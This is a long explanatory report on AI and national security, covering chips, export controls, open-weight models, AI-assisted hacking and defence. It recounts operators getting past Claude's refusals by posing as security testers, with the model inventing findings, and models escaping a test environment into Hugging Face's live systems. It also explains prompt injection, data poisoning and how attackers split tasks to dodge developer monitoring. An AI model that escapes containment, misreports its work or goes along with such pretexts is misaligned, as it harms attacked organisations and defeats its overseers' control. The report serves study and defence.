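# AI and national security: arms races, export controls and threat monitoring

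## Why AI is a national security question

National security is the protection of a state and its people against attack and coercion. AI matters to it because general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do useful work for armies, spies and hackers, such as reading foreign documents, writing software and searching computer systems for weak points. Only a few companies can build the best of these models, even fewer can make the chips they require, and governments have learned that they can withhold both the models and the chips from a rival. The US and Chinese governments both see progress in AI as critical to their economic and military strength, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a preview of the September summit between the two presidents.

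### Models, training and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess, the same frontier model can draft a contract, translate a letter, write code and operate a computer. As AI improves, a model that is at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how AI models gain their abilities through training, rather than through line-by-line programming like ordinary software. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network takes in an example, such as a passage of text, and produces an output; an algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce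 it. Pre-training, the first and most demanding stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. Post-training then prepares the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, and a company can try it on a competitor's model without access to that model's weights.

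Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, which means using the weights to compute an answer to a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. But popular services answer enormous numbers of questions, and newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they reply, so running models also takes a great many chips.

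The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor their use, refuse requests, fix a fault for everyone at once or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. (Most such models are not fully open source, because the training data and training code stay private.) Publishing the weights lets researchers examine the model, hospitals use it without sending patient records to another company, and countries with little money adapt it to their own languages instead of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a new model.

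The freedom to download and modify open-weight models also has drawbacks. A user with some skill can retrain a model to remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. No one can recall the model either, because deleting it from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Closed weights could also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

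### Why training takes so many chips

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. The more compute AI companies amass, the better the models they can produce, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Training consists of a vast amount of simple arithmetic that developers can divide among chips working in parallel. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A run that uses 100,000 chips for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years.

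AI chips need large, fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, because they can only work on numbers that have reached them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 H100s just to hold the model. Chips must fetch weights from memory repeatedly, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Chipmakers therefore place stacks of very fast "high-bandwidth memory" beside the processor. CNAS wants stronger export controls on this memory as well as on chips.

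The links between chips matter for a similar reason. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) point out that a handful of chips could train a frontier model a decade ago, but performance now depends heavily on how fast tens of thousands of chips can exchange results. Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack so tightly that they behave almost like a single machine. Huawei's chips are weaker, so it plans to compensate by connecting 8,192 at a time, with slower links between the more distant ones.

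Compute is as much an industrial matter as a scientific one. Customs officers can count chips and stop them at a border, which is harder to do with ideas about how to train a model, because those spread through papers and people.

### Dual use, export controls and licences

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or other harmful uses. AI that repairs software is an example. Programs contain flaws that let an outsider do something the programmer never intended. A model that can find such a flaw by reading the code can write a correction, but it can also write a program that exploits the flaw.

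In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). The company had not explicitly trained it for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which Anthropic reported made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. In one test covering roughly 7,000 entry points into software projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while two earlier Claude models got no higher than the third level of the test's five-level severity scale. If the skill comes from general competence, a developer will struggle to remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to patch them.

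States have long used export controls to deal with dual-use goods. An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed items or know-how abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government licence. The government can attach conditions to a licence, and can suspend or revoke it. In the United States, the main law for dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. The Act gives the president broad authority and, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

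*Export Control Reform* (2019), the Act's text in the United States Code, defines "export" to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as shipping goods overseas. An engineer in California who explains controlled know-how to a colleague on a temporary work visa has therefore exported it under the Act. The Commerce Department keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that it considers a threat. It can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence. In June 2026, the department used these powers to require licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as a warning to every country that relies on American AI.

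Congress wrote competing aims into the same statute. Controls should preserve American military superiority, but the government may use them only after weighing the effect on the economy, and American companies have to stay competitive in world markets. Congress also acknowledged in the policy statement that controls generally work less well when one country alone imposes them on items buyers can easily get elsewhere. How well unilateral controls on AI work therefore depends a good deal on what buyers can get elsewhere.

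### Who makes the leading models and chips

The strongest closed models in late 2026 are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Gul counts dozens of capable developers with very different origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai came from Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered in June. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are among the best known. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on an autumn survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Chinese models hold most of the top places among the site's most popular open models.

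*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The Hugging Face survey gives a similar range of two to five months.

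Other estimates of the gap between the two countries differ. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he would not be surprised to see Chinese models start to dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Many in the industry say the gap is closing fast, but Raschka's figures for open-weight models support this only modestly, because the lag has fluctuated more than it has shrunk. Llama 3.1, a large American model of 2024, was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

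A lag measured in days on a general index can also hide a larger lag in a skill that matters for security. In a joint British and American government assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, Kimi K3 did not gain the most serious kind of control over its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. All these comparisons cover only released models, and laboratories may have had stronger ones for some time.

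The American lead is wider in chips, though it depends on Taiwanese factories. Companies that design AI chips mostly leave the manufacturing to others. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips (Taipei Times, 2026). China's leading designer is Huawei, and SMIC manufactures its chips. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can, partly because US controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million from Nvidia, and each of Huawei's newest chips to deliver about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. On those figures,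 Huawei would produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia.

The estimate for total output is consistent with two facts that seem to contradict it. Chinese designers now supply more than half of China's AI chip market, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, and Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware. A company can train a good model on domestic chips while the country as a whole remains short of them.

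Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18 per cent, because its chips are weaker on average. These estimates rely on customs records, which are likely to miss some smuggled chips, and they count chips by location, so they do not show which chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

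Money explains much of this concentration. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, which soon rules out almost everyone. The United States has both the chip designers and the richest buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Taiwan makes the chips but keeps few of them. China has large technology companies, a home market that buys domestic chips, and many developers who compete as hard with one another as with the Americans.

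### The choices that follow

When a company finds that its model can break into software, it has to decide who gets to use the model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure critical software. That gave some defenders a head start, but everyone outside the group had to wait. A general release would have helped many more defenders, but also attackers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't limit access in this way, because anyone can download them and the release can't be undone.

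Selling chips to China brings American companies revenue and may keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology, but it also adds to a rival's compute. Critics in Washington raised that objection when President Trump decided in late 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the best. Models are also a source of influence, and *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Hugging Face survey lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) and Claude Fable 5 at $50.

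Threat monitoring is the search through data for signs of attack, hostile activity or disease. A wider search may catch more threats, but it also covers more people who have done nothing wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems that help governments interpret vast data streams could also be used for surveillance and social control.

A developer or an army that fears a rival may also cut short its testing of a model to save time. If a country believes it leads by about three months, a three-month test programme would seem to use up the whole lead. But too little testing can cause harm, and in military systems that harm could be severe. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

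## How AI helps attackers

Breaking into a computer network is mostly patient work. An intruder surveys the target, looks for a weak point, gets in, collects passwords, moves from machine to machine and searches the files for something worth taking. Each stage used to need people with scarce and expensive skills. AI models can now do much of this work, and an attacker who rents or downloads one can run many copies at once, so a group that could never have hired ten experts can attempt intrusions that used to require them.

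The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The prediction appears in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter in its annual review. In an earlier forecast covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon make full use of AI in advanced operations. It thought most other groups would adapt commercial and open models, and that capable open models would lower the barrier for them.

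Until 2025, known misuse mostly involved people asking a model for help with attacks they still carried out themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski mention more convincing scam emails, faster writing of malicious software, and translation.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

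The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved a few key steps: the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one person could supervise well over a dozen such jobs at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around this by posing as employees of security firms and presenting the work as a test of defences.

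Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time they had saved. Their tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use every day. The way the group combined them was new, as was the volume of work it could get through.

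The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures effort, and Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests. It doesn't show how many of the 30 targets a team of human hackers would have broken into. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own service, so it can't know how much the group did by other means.

### What tests of newer models have measured

Researchers measure hacking skill more directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures the NCSC reported in March 2026, which cover eighteen months of progress on one simulated company network. In that time, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about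 £65. No model completed the whole attack. The models did badly where they had seen little training data and where they had to manage several processes at once, and defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

Claude Mythos Preview passed that limit within weeks. In April, it became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished this range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

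In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the same range to test Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. The test provided the first good evidence of what an open-weight model could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times.

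The one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the public versions would have refused more often. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks unaided if someone gives it initial access and directs it to attack.

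By autumn the easy ranges were no longer informative, and AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models were given only an objective and had to work out their own methods. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

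AISI again ran the models without their cyber safeguards. Zorz lists other reasons for caution:

- No human or AI team was there to respond to the intrusion.
- One of the Windows protections was off for technical reasons.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

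Still, the result is hard to square with the idea that models can only follow a path someone has left for them.

It is less clear how far this extends to well-defended targets. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk, which means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. These findings may be compatible, since "well protected" has no fixed meaning. The model improved much more at breaking in than at evading detection, where Irregular scored it at 52 per cent against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

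Attackers don't need the best model, and open-weight models are improving too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. The two performed about equally well, and neither finished the hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Defenders therefore have a few months to prepare before the same capabilities are available in models whose safeguards attackers can remove.

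### What a cheap attempt buys

An attack that nearly always fails is likely to succeed eventually if it is cheap enough to repeat many times. At the NCSC's figure of £65 per attempt, £10,000 buys about 154 attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 154 fail is 0.99^154, or about 21 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79 per cent.

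Some models cost far less than £65. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model did not get as far, though.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can greatly reduce the benefit of trying repeatedly. If one target in a hundred has a weakness the model always finds, and the other 99 have none it can find, the average chance of success is still 1 per cent. But an attacker who picks one target at random and tries 154 times also has a 1 per cent chance of getting in, not the 79 per cent that independent attempts would give, because every attempt after the first repeats the same result. The Zero Energy runs look rather like this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and more runs would probably have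 failed too.

Defenders may also respond to a noisy first attempt by closing the hole or blocking the attacker, which lowers the odds that a second attempt succeeds. But an agent can learn from its failures, which raises those odds. An attacker can also spread the 154 attempts over many organisations, which makes them more independent, though organisations that run the same software share the same flaws. The calculation therefore applies better to a criminal who will rob anyone than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

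The £65 also doesn't cover the work people still have to do, which is to check the model's claims, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did, and then use the access. When attempts are this cheap, that work may well become the main cost.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

Many security specialists object that attention to AI distracts from the real problem, which is that organisations leave known flaws unpatched, keep default passwords and forget about old accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI lets attackers exploit such gaps at scale but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

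The record of real attacks mostly supports them. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

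Three weeks later the NCSC's message had changed, and it warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap models with ready-made hacking frameworks written to help organisations test their own defences. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Yet the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and judged that good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The total number of attacks may not have risen either, because some attackers may simply have switched to AI tools.

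The objection is right about what organisations should do first, but it is weaker as a reason to worry less about AI. Many organisations have got away with neglecting the basics because nobody had time to look for their mistakes. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

The rule about old weaknesses also has at least one exception. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The models used stolen credentials, but they also found a previously unknown flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the test, who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. That criticism is fair, but the models were still skilled enough to find the flaw.

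### Biological misuse

A model used for hacking can retry a failed attack within seconds, whereas growing a dangerous virus takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A would-be attacker may also have to get past companies that screen DNA orders. A model that answers biology questions well may therefore be of limited help in a laboratory, and researchers have tried to measure how well models answer questions separately from how much they help with laboratory work.

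The early studies tested planning on paper. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic ran a smaller trial with a much better model, Claude Opus 4, and found that plans written with its help scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker, and released it with stricter safeguards.

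In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with just the internet. Those percentages represent roughly four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a big help).

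The best laboratory evidence shows no clear benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one. It is weak evidence about trained scientists, who would have less trouble with the practical work, and no evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### AI systems as targets

Attackers can also target the AI systems themselves. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, which would give a thief a frontier model without the cost of training it. To secure GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added encryption, tighter protection of the weights and isolated test environments, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. For hacking, a stolen model might give the thief only a short lead, roughly four to seven months if that is how far open-weight models trail.

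Attackers may be able to corrupt a model they can't steal. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm summarising advice from Britain's data protection regulator, describes data poisoning as an attempt to corrupt the data a model learns from. Developers are exposed to this because they collect much of their training data from public sources, which strangers can add to. Woodward and Rogoyski report growing evidence of poisoned code repositories, the shared online stores where programmers get ready-made software. An AI coding agent that uses one can copy the malicious code into other projects without anyone noticing, and some of it may end up in the training data of future models. The effects can take weeks or months to appear, so they may be hard to trace to their source.

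Attackers can also interfere with a model after training by writing something that it will read. In what Lewis Silkin calls indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in outside material, and the AI system treats them as legitimate commands. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions it should follow and text it should only read. Attackers can even hide instructions in the descriptions of the software tools that an agent uses.

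The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a chatbot that can only summarise web pages follows a hidden instruction, the user gets a bad summary. If the agent can also read private files and send email, the same mistake could leak those files to a stranger. Companies can reduce the danger by giving an agent fewer permissions or requiring a person to approve risky actions, but then the agent saves them less work.

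## How AI helps defenders find flaws and intrusions

Defenders try to fix software flaws before anyone exploits them and to catch intruders who get in anyway. Fixing a flaw means finding it, confirming that it is real, writing and testing a patch, and installing the patch on every machine that runs the software. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has helped less with the later steps, and attackers can exploit a flaw until the patch is installed everywhere.

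### Finding flaws

Programmers have long looked for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, or by paying experts to read the code. A language model can also read the code, identify a likely mistake and write an input that triggers it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, to test how well AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of real open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were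 37 and 25 per cent. A patch took 45 minutes on average. These totals pool all seven teams' results, so a company that uses just one of the systems should expect lower figures.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, an older language that much basic infrastructure still uses.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, so the average covers proofs that a flaw exists and correct assessments of bug reports as well as repairs. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and model use in the final, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. That figure is on the high side, because several teams did the same work and some of the money went on flaws they found but didn't repair. DARPA then paid the finalists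 to try their systems on software in daily use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a small database engine built into many other programs. Walker (2025) writes in *A summer of security* that only attackers knew of the flaw and that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that they might use it. The agent found it in time to stop them. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real attack of this kind. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company declined to explain how it was done, so outsiders can't tell how much the analysts' tip had already narrowed the search.

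### Confirming them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, searched for flaws on a far larger scale. About 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

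Partners mostly repair their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't count those repairs. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes running totals for these (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves some of the figures from May.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
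|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the project. By November they had reviewed about 17 per cent of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace, and some confirmed flaws remain unreported because it hasn't yet had the capacity to report them. It also sent maintainers 3,225 unreviewed findings, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

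The 94.2 per cent figure is generous because it includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Of 34 published reports about curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. A model can correctly find that code misbehaves but wrongly conclude that an attacker could exploit it, because that depends on how people run the program.

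The curl figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which treats the project as close to a failure. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. That count is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces it to the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas maintainers have in fact released fixes for 629 findings. The larger total stood at 421 when Garrity looked in September, so it rose by about 200 in the period when VulnCheck saw 15. (VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral accountant.)

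VulnCheck's case is stronger on how dangerous the flaws are. It has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker, or the repairs may have come in time.

### Repairing and testing

Even on the better count, maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Between May and November they released fixes for 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate the 4,458 still open in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The wait should be shorter, because some reports describe trivial flaws and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. Still, the queue has roughly tripled since May.

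Reviewing a patch usually takes longer than writing it. A model can draft one in minutes, but the draft may stop a crash by disabling a feature that users need, or block one route to the flaw and leave another open. Automated tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for, so a maintainer has to read the change and decide whether to support it for years. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

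Many of these people are unpaid. The team that handles flaw reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many widely used JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the team still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far.

Companies that repair their own code move faster because they have paid staff and don't need an outsider's agreement to change it. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A human still has to approve each fix before it goes live, SecurityWeek reports.

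### Installing the repair

Developers sometimes fix a security flaw in a project's main code but not in the released version that people use, which leaves those users unprotected. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses these missing fixes. Finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy, for attackers as well as defenders.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, even if the written details are secret, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. By convention, researchers keep those details private for 90 days, or for around 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents undermine this arrangement because they can turn public clues into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

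The last step, installing the patch, is slow mostly for practical reasons. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and a factory may need its supplier's approval before it changes the software on a machine. Some old devices no longer have a supplier. AI can list the affected machines, put the urgent ones first and test the patch on a copy of the system, but a person still has to accept the interruption and the risk that something breaks. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster, and to use long-established precautions, such as a second login step, that help even when a patch is late.

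### Watching for intruders

Networks produce far more records than people can read, so software has long been used to pick out suspicious events. Google has used a system called FACADE since 2018 to look for employees who misuse their access. It processes billions of events a day and can learn without examples of past attacks. Analysts rank and investigate the alerts from such systems, largely by piecing together who did what on which machine. Language models are well suited to that investigative work, and Google has added one to Timesketch, its tool for examining computer records, to carry out the first stage of an investigation.

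Woodward and Rogoyski cite security providers who say AI has cut investigations from hours to minutes. They also cite an IBM survey in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. Organisations that buy a lot of AI probably spend more on security in general, so some of that saving may have other causes.

People still decide whether to act, because disconnecting a server might stop a thief or interrupt the payroll, and frontier models remain unreliable and hard to validate in a working network. The newest models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, which favours detection for now.

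### How developers monitor their users

The developer of a closed model can see the attacker's instructions, which a network defender can't. Automated classifiers check requests and answers as they pass, and people review some of what the classifiers flag. This works well against someone who bluntly asks for malicious software, but badly against someone who divides an operation into innocent-looking tasks, as the spies of 2025 did. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one will get through. To notice that, a developer has to keep the requests and compare them.

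AI developers publish some of the misuse they detect. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. That October, OpenAI said it had disrupted over 40 networks of abusive users since early 2024. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks, agents that behaved destructively and stolen customer credentials, but doesn't give the number of cases. These disclosures cover only misuse a developer noticed and chose to report, so they can't show how much it missed.

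The loss of privacy became a commercial dispute in 2026. Businesses with sensitive data had been able to arrange "zero data retention", under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. On 9 June Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. It has since extended the rule to each new model of the same class, up to Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Covered Models*. By default no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

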